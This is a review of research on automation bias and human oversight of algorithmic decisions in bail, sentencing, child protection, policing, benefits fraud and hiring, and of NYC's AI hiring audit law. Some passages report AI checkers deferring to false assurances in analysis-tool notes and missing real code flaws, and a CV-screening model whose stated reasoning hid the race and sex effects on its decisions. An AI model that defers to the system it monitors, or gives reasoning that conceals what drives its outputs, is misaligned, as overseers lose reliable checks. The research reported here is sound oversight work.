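A judge may follow a recommendation because it contains information about the defendant or because following it offers protection if something goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated these reasons with a natural experiment, in which a rule change takes the place of random assignment. Kentucky used a checklist to score defendants' risk from 0 to 24, and court officers could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011 a new law kept the scoring the same but recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

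Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between scores of 13 and 14, whose predicted risk was nearly the same. Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail (no money bail). They had the milder label, and fewer of them had a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation appears to have added 6.2 points.

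However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference across that line was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation had an estimated effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Since only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

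That estimate applies to cases near the cutoff. Albright also looked at people with no risk factors who faced only a misdemeanour charge. Judges could hardly have learned anything from hearing that these defendants were low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the judge was wrong, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After the law took effect, a judge could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation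 than to give a reason for overriding it.

If judges fear blame this much, they should find a recommendation to detain harder to reject when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow such recommendations just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, so public scrutiny made the judges more compliant without noticeably improving their decisions. If a tool overstated the risk of one group, that group would suffer most from this caution.

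### Whether judges override the right cases

The same three researchers had earlier studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), those judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

Court records alone cannot show whether these overrides were right, because they don't show what people kept in jail would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with similar scores, and 10% of those released miss a court date or are arrested again. A lenient judge releases 90%, and the figure is 13%. Extending this trend in a straight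 line gives an estimate of 14% if everyone were released. The researchers used estimates of this kind to compare each judge's results with those of the algorithm releasing the same share of people.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, note that the study had only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

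The better judges were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also reacted less to irrelevant events. The weaker judges' release rate fell by up to about 12 points after they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance than better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

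Counting arrests as misconduct could favour the algorithm if police arrest some groups more readily than others. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

If most overrides are poor, following the tool more often should help. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The more compliant judges released over three times as many defendants as the least compliant ones, with smaller racial disparities in detention and no difference in reoffending. Compliant judges may differ from others in other ways, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.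 The result may also depend on the tool's quality.

### How overrides create disparities

A recommendation that treats two groups alike can still widen the gap between them. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) found that Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates before the law. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely to receive lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

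Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. For example, one judge might see 90 white and 10 Black defendants and grant lenient bail to 60% of each group, while another sees 50 of each and grants it to 30% of each group. An auditor who checked each judge separately would find no racial difference, but together the two judges grant lenient bail to 49% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants. When Albright allowed for differences in how individual judges responded, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

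In Virginia, the problem seems closer to selective adherence. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues of more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. The software recommended alternatives to jail, such as probation, for low-risk offenders. Its recommendations made these offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. They also narrowed the gap between men and women. But judges rejected the recommended alternative more often for Black offenders, who received it 6% less often than similar white offenders and spent about a month longer in jail on average.

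Ho also concludes that following the software's recommendations reduces reoffending. When the software recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 26% if the judge chose jail. This comparison is weak evidence, because judges may have considered factors the software did not and jailed the people who seemed most likely to reoffend.

### Small effects across whole court systems

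Large effects on some decisions have not produced large changes overall. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia. This is compatible with Albright's results because some people who were spared bail could have afforded it and would have stayed out of jail anyway.

The first randomised trial of such a tool took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only when a case number ended in an even digit (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time, but that their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. This held across race and sex. The 70% includes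 cases where judges would have made the same decision without the PSA, so f was lower. With 1,891 cases, the trial could have missed a small effect.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that these tools have had modest effects at most, and see no evidence that judges rely on them too much. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias in their methods. Nearly all the evidence is American, and most of the tools are simple point systems. Judges might respond differently to a language model that generates arguments for its recommendation.

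Judges sometimes rely little on a tool because they never look at its advice, which protects them from its bias but also means they are not overseeing it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials about a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. Most ignored it. Some objected on principle, including one who said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But the most common complaint was that the tool was not useful, and some judges did not know where to find its recommendations.

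### Child protection in Allegheny County

The best evidence of reviewers correcting a biased system comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff who decide which reports to investigate have seen a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of these decisions with what the score alone would have decided. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the score alone, but it was 9 points with screeners making the decisions. Pruss attributes the reduction to screeners considering each case as a whole and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations. The researchers repeated the analysis after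 the county supplied updated data, and their main conclusion did not change.

The county never intended the score to decide every case, so this comparison does not show whether the tool increased or reduced disparities. A smaller gap also does not prove that the screeners investigated the right families.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* provides more direct evidence that screeners could recognise errors. A technical fault had caused the system to show wrong scores for some calls, and the researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had their own basis for judging the risk.

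This is encouraging for human oversight, but a slight hidden bias may be harder to catch than a technical fault, particularly if the bias comes from the records the screener consults.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face recognition to search a database for people who resemble someone in an image, often from a security camera. Officers are usually supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. In January 2025, The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It counted eight known wrongful arrests in the United States. Police could have ruled out most of these eight people with basic checks, such as asking for an alibi or comparing tattoos.

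Police sometimes checked a match by putting the person's photograph in a line-up and asking a witness to choose. This check was not independent, because the software had selected that person for looking like the offender, and a witness could easily make the same mistake. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020, the person asked to choose was a security contractor who had seen the offender only on video. New York police arrested another man, Trevis Williams, in 2025 after a victim picked out his photograph, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described.

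The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar error with an AI's predictions. For police, a useful check would have to rely on evidence other than the face, such as phone location records or fingerprints.

These cases show how a check can fail, but not how often. Police rarely publish how many searches they run or how many lead to a correct arrest, and a wrongful arrest may never become known unless the person can prove it. Most of the known victims are Black. Some algorithms' higher false match rates for certain groups may have contributed, as may differences in whose photographs are in police databases and whom police investigate.

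### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to select applications for childcare benefits that might contain errors or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed each high-scoring application by hand but received no explanation of why the model had selected it, so officials had too little information to review the system.

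The official could look for mistakes in the family's paperwork, but could not tell whether the score had a legitimate basis. This kind of review can leave a bias intact even if every official is careful. Suppose 20% of applications contain a minor error, regardless of the applicant's nationality. If the model selects 10% of applications from non-Dutch families and 5% from Dutch families, accurate reviews will find errors in 2% of all non-Dutch applications and only 1% of all Dutch ones. In both groups, 20% of reviews will find an error, so the selection will look equally justified.

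The penalties made this much worse. The authority often demanded repayment of the full benefit over small mistakes, and it wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The model was only one cause, alongside harsh rules and investigations that officials began without it, so the number of victims does not measure the effect of the model's bias.

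### Why reliance differs from the laboratory

High stakes alone do not make people check an AI's output, as the wrongful arrests and the Dutch scandal show. Who suffers from a mistake probably matters more. A bail judge may face public anger over a bad release, while an unnecessary detention mainly harms the defendant. This gives the judge a reason to ignore advice to release people, which may explain much of the low reliance in Utah.

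Accountability can make people either more or less likely to defer to automated recommendations. Some laboratory studies have found that it reduces automation bias, but judges facing re-election more often followed recommendations to detain. Having to explain their reasoning may make people check more carefully, but those who mainly fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

Experience helps explain why judges resist advice, because they start with firm views of their own, as the European recruiters and bankers did. But it does not seem to explain which judges resist advice well, because the better and worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city had served for similar lengths of time. The Allegheny screeners also had the advantage of useful information that did not come from the score. The Dutch officials had no explanation of the score, and some police officers did not look for other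 evidence.

The difference may come partly from the task rather than the people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which participants predicted reoffending and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In some cases they already agreed with the advice, but the figure still suggests that ordinary people can also be hard to sway, and that participants in the hiring experiment were unusually easy to influence because the CVs were nearly identical.

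When reliance is low, the reviewers' own biases matter more than the AI's. If f is 0.1, a 20-point gap in the AI's recommendations adds only 2 points to the gap in final decisions, while nine tenths of any gap in the judges' own decisions remains.

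## Which safeguards for reviewers have been tested

A good safeguard makes reviewers reject more of an AI's wrong advice without rejecting much more of its correct advice. Telling them to ignore the AI would stop them from accepting wrong advice, but they would lose the correct advice too. Many trials report only an overall score, so a gain on one kind of advice can hide a loss on the other. Most also used errors unrelated to race or sex, so their results apply only indirectly to hidden bias.

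### Warnings about the AI

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence or two about the AI's accuracy before reviewers begin. In their first experiment on warnings, Vicente and Matute gave 175 students a version of their tissue-classification task, with an AI that always mislabelled one kind of sample. Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. On the samples that the AI mislabelled, the three groups had error rates of 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively.

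Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy. The group told the error rate did better, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps the warning simply made people look at the samples more carefully. It does not seem to have worked by correcting their beliefs about accuracy. Students who read nothing about accuracy guessed that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's guess, yet they still followed the bad advice most often.

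A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes gave mixed results. In the second experiment, with 198 people, it cut errors on the mislabelled samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The error rate was 32% with the warning, 35% without it and 4% for people who worked alone. After the AI was turned off, the rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had always worked alone. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced inherited bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had always worked alone, although it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

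The warnings rarely led people to reject correct advice. In the first experiment, students who received a warning did as well as the others on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. This was an easy test, though, because people could classify nearly every sample without help by looking at the colour of the cells. A recruiter who starts to doubt a correct recommendation has no equally simple way to check it.

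*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning given to people using a hiring dashboard. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used the dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details. About a third had read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, while those who had read only a basic description of the dashboard opened 8.

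The extra checking did not lead to better choices. Warned participants chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the control group chose 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant, but the warned participants rated their own decisions higher. Both groups chose well on average, which left little room for improvement, and a larger study might find a benefit. An employer that counted clicks, or asked recruiters how careful they had been, could conclude that a warning had worked even if their choices had not improved.

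Longer preparation does not reliably protect reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given flawed suggestions. There is only weak evidence that taking an implicit association test helps recruiters.

### Signals on individual cases

Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested more specific signals with 72 physicians who had AI training. Each physician assessed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on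 a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average from three AI models of different families.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three patients with wrong recommendations, scores for those patients would have risen by about 15 points. But the overall score can't be used to tell whether the signals also led physicians to reject correct recommendations. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

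The checking models also had an advantage they would often lack in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the checkers had no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors come from a model's own training, and other models may have learned to make them too. For example, in the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, all the gender biases found favoured women, whichever company had built the model.

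Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of them result from a bias that all three checkers share. If each checker independently misses a fifth of the other 80, on average fewer than one of those 80 will get past all three. All 20 biased recommendations will get past them and be marked as approved. The reviewer then has less reason to look at the very cases she needs to examine.

An AI checker may also defer to the system it is supposed to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that look for security flaws in computer code. Each model saw code together with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes gave a false assurance that the code contained a safety check, and others gave a false alarm that a check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points.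 False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because they tended to make the model look for the check, which it then found.

Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help, and the instruction that initially worked best failed on new code. A separate check worked better, in which the model compared each note with the code in one request and a later request included which notes had turned out to be false. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not significant.

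An employer that wants an AI checker should therefore probably give it the CV and the job requirements without the first model's score. The checker then couldn't defer to the score, but it might still share the first model's bias. A paired test on the live case might do more, though none of these trials tested one. Software could send the same CV to the screening model several times under different names and alert the recruiter if the recommendation changed with the name. This would not require a second model free of the bias, but it would cover only the attributes that somebody chose to vary.

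### Explanations

An explanation might expose a bad recommendation or make it more convincing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in one of the few safeguard trials to use a systematically biased AI. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

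Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI model's outputs protect clinicians from the model's bias. The clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they used biased models, and the explanations did not undo this harm.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in other medical imaging research, reviewing 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. Explanations that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and explanations, but the gain from adding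 explanations was not significant. Explanations that used similar examples or familiar medical concepts looked more promising in several studies, though Ud Din and colleagues call the overall evidence methodologically fragile.

In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together across many kinds of task. Explanations can still help in some situations, even if their average effect is near zero. Liu and Gao cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a recruiter can check "This applicant has no forklift licence" in a few seconds, but if the explanation is "This applicant's experience is a weak match", checking it takes her about as long as judging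 the application from scratch, so she gains little from it and may just accept it.

The format of an explanation also affects reviewers' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis.

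Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise the AI's mistakes, but their own figures give this little support:

| What radiologists saw | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, but they accepted more of the correct ones, so the main benefit seems to have been less under-reliance. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant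 gain.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although doctors often consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that having five options made the list look complete, so radiologists stopped thinking about what it left out. A shortlist of applicants could have the same effect on a recruiter.

No explanation format helps with a bias that the explanation omits. For example, Karvonen and Marks found that race or sex changed a model's decisions about CVs, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

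### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers can also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. Liu and Gao cite a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance. Participants liked the most effective versions least, which is a practical problem because busy staff may enter any first answer just to see the AI's.

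Recruiters may mind less if they have to read applications before seeing an automated ranking. Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which people who read the applications first were more satisfied with their decisions, and felt more capable, than people who saw the ranking first.

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may give that advice too little weight when it is correct. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. With a very accurate AI, deciding first could do more harm than good.

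Answering before seeing the model's answer also doesn't stop reviewers from picking up its bias over a long session. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and they still drifted towards the model's bias, apparently because they had learned from its earlier answers. An employer could reduce this problem by having recruiters judge a whole batch of applications before they see any scores, or by never showing the scores to a few recruiters.

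### Effort, pay and accountability

Small differences in the effort needed to object can change how often people do so. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

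People who had to enter a figure objected less often. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also changed fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, but it did not clearly change how well they told correct suggestions from wrong ones. Many organisations require a written justification when a reviewer overrides the AI but not when she agrees with it. This requirement probably reduces overrides, including justified ones.

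Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the offer had no measurable effect. The bonus was only £0.75. Still, motivation may not have been the main obstacle, since participants caught 82% of miscopied figures and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In a third comparison, some participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and others saw three correct ones, which made no difference to how they handled the rest.

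People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, but this doesn't show that employers should choose sceptics as reviewers, because four of the seven AI suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. Scepticism improves accuracy when an AI is wrong more than half the time, but it could easily reduce accuracy when the AI is usually right.

The case for accountability rests mainly on aviation research. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people doing a simulated flying task made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues found no such benefit in hiring. One group of participants read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. That group did no more checking than the control group and made no better choices.

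Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants in experiments already expect researchers to evaluate them, so an extra instruction may add little. Earlier studies also suggest that people perform better when they must explain how they reached a decision than when they must answer for its result. The second explanation is consistent with the behavior of the judges who followed more recommendations to detain before an election, since voters were likely to blame them for results. A manager who wants careful reviews should probably ask a recruiter which facts she checked rather than why a hire went wrong.

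### Checks on the reviewers

An organisation can also measure how well its reviewers work and give them a second opinion. Most precedents for this come from other fields.

Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. An employer could similarly mix invented applications with wrong scores into a recruiter's queue. Beck and colleagues suggest planting test items throughout a task but did not try it. If a recruiter catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, though her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The employer would have to pool results from several recruiters or keep testing for some time to get a more precise estimate.

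Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the employer adds 50 planted errors, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 2% to almost 7%, and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because a recruiter who catches every missing licence may still overlook scores that are slightly too low for one group.

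In many European breast-screening programmes, it is standard for two radiologists to examine each mammogram independently. In hiring, the second reader should not see the AI's score. Beck and colleagues point out that when people have seen the same AI suggestions, their agreement can make their work look better than it is, because the suggestions may have misled them all in the same way.

A second reader can also keep a reviewer from overturning the AI's correct advice. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 2% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who doubted 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones increased the number of errors from 20 to 102. Suppose a second, equally skilled person reads only the 114 cases the first reviewer doubts, and they overturn the AI only when both disagree with it. Together they correct about 13 errors and overturn about 10 correct outputs, which leaves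 17 errors. The benefit will be smaller if their mistakes are not independent, for example if the same unusual CVs mislead both.

Employers can use a log of overrides to look for bias in the AI or its reviewers if they count overturned rejections and overturned acceptances separately for each group. An employer needs about 435 reviewed rejections from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers overturn 5% of one group's rejections and 10% of another's. A higher rate for one group could mean that the AI rejects too many good applicants from that group or that reviewers favour it. Having other people judge the same applications without names would help distinguish between these explanations.

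### A protocol for screening CVs

Suppose an employer receives 2,400 applications for a job, and its AI recommends 1,400 and rejects 1,000. Recruiters cannot read them all. They can read a sample carefully and use the results to decide whether to rely on the remaining scores. The table combines the safeguards into one procedure and gives the evidence for each step:

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
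| Before using the AI, recruiters judge matched CVs under different names, which gives a baseline for their own bias. | Inferred from experiments on inherited bias |
| The employer tells recruiters how often the AI is wrong and describes its known errors. | Laboratory trials with AI advice, with mixed results |
| Recruiters review a random sample of rejections and recommendations. | Statistical reasoning |
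| They judge each CV against written requirements, without the name or score, and see the AI's advice after finishing the batch. | Deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI but may waste correct advice; judging in batches is untested here |
| The screen then shows each factual claim behind the AI's advice beside the relevant part of the CV. | Indirect for people; separate checks helped one of two AI models in Liu and Gao |
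| Recruiters give a one-line reason whether they accept or reject the advice. | Inferred from Beck and colleagues |
| A second recruiter, who sees neither the score nor the first decision, reads every disputed case and some undisputed ones. Both must disagree with the AI to overturn it. | Carried over from radiology |
| The employer adds 20 invented applications with wrong scores. | Carried over from baggage screening |
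| It counts overturned rejections and acceptances by group. | Statistical reasoning |

The procedure as a whole is untested, and some steps may interfere with each other. For example, combining a warning with planted errors could make recruiters doubt too many correct recommendations. The requirement for two people to disagree with the AI is partly meant to limit that damage.

Suppose the 1,000 rejections include 500 from each of two groups, and recruiters review 100 from each group along with 100 recommendations. Adding the 20 invented applications makes 320 reviews, which would take about 53 hours at ten minutes each. The second readings might add another 15 or 20 hours. Reading all 2,400 applications once would take 400 hours.

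The applicant from the first section, whom the model rejected with a score of 0.46, has a one-in-five chance of a review. If both recruiters independently judge that she meets the requirements, she gets an interview. But most wrongly rejected applicants will not be in the sample, so the results are more useful for learning about the AI than for correcting a few of its decisions.

If the recruiters overturn 22 of the 100 sampled rejections in her group and 8 of the 100 in the other, the z statistic for the difference is 2.77, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At those rates, the AI probably wrongly rejected about 110 people in her group and 40 in the other. Interviewing only the 30 found in the sample would leave about 120 people wrongly rejected. The employer should stop relying on the scores for this job, have people read the remaining rejections, and run paired tests to find out what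 the model is reacting to.

Equal rates would be less informative, because if the model and the recruiters both mark candidates down for career breaks, the recruiters will uphold those rejections even without seeing a name or a score. The employer could check for this in the first step by including pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break, but someone would first have to suspect that career breaks matter.

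## What legal duties to audit and oversee have achieved

A law can require employers to look for bias in their hiring software, or to have people check its recommendations. New York City has required audits since July 2023, long enough to see how employers responded. The European Union has written detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not apply until December 2027, so they have to be judged on other evidence.

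### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must tell applicants about the tool and publish a summary of the audit, including selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. If the tool produces scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median.

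Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action if the results are bad. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with audits by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

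Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke it. The city applies the law to a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that it needs no audit, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score. Gerchick and colleagues cite a finding by Groves and colleagues that industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

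Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. They found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all companies on that list use software to manage applications. Of the 25 reports from 2023, they could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13.

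Employers had little reason to fear punishment. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case of the city enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

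The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants to such employers often don't know they have anything to complain about. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI performs these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

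### What the published audits can miss

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for race or for race and sex combined. But Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. Both figures can be right, because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios and each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did.

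The ratios are hard to interpret. Auditors may combine data from several employers and different kinds of job, and in 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for. As in the pymetrics records, an acceptable pooled ratio can hide adverse impact in individual positions, and an audit that reported only the pooled figure would still satisfy the New York law. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a similar result at Barcelona's public employment agency, where a check of the overall figures found no disparities, but an audit of the whole process found five.

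An employer can post an audit that contains none of its own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include some of the same results. Pooling data helps because a single job may attract too few applicants from a group to test for bias. But the law could require separate results for each job with enough applicants, and a pooled figure for the rest.

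Using the median as the cutoff can also hide a gap. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants take a test, and half of each group scores above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are white, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

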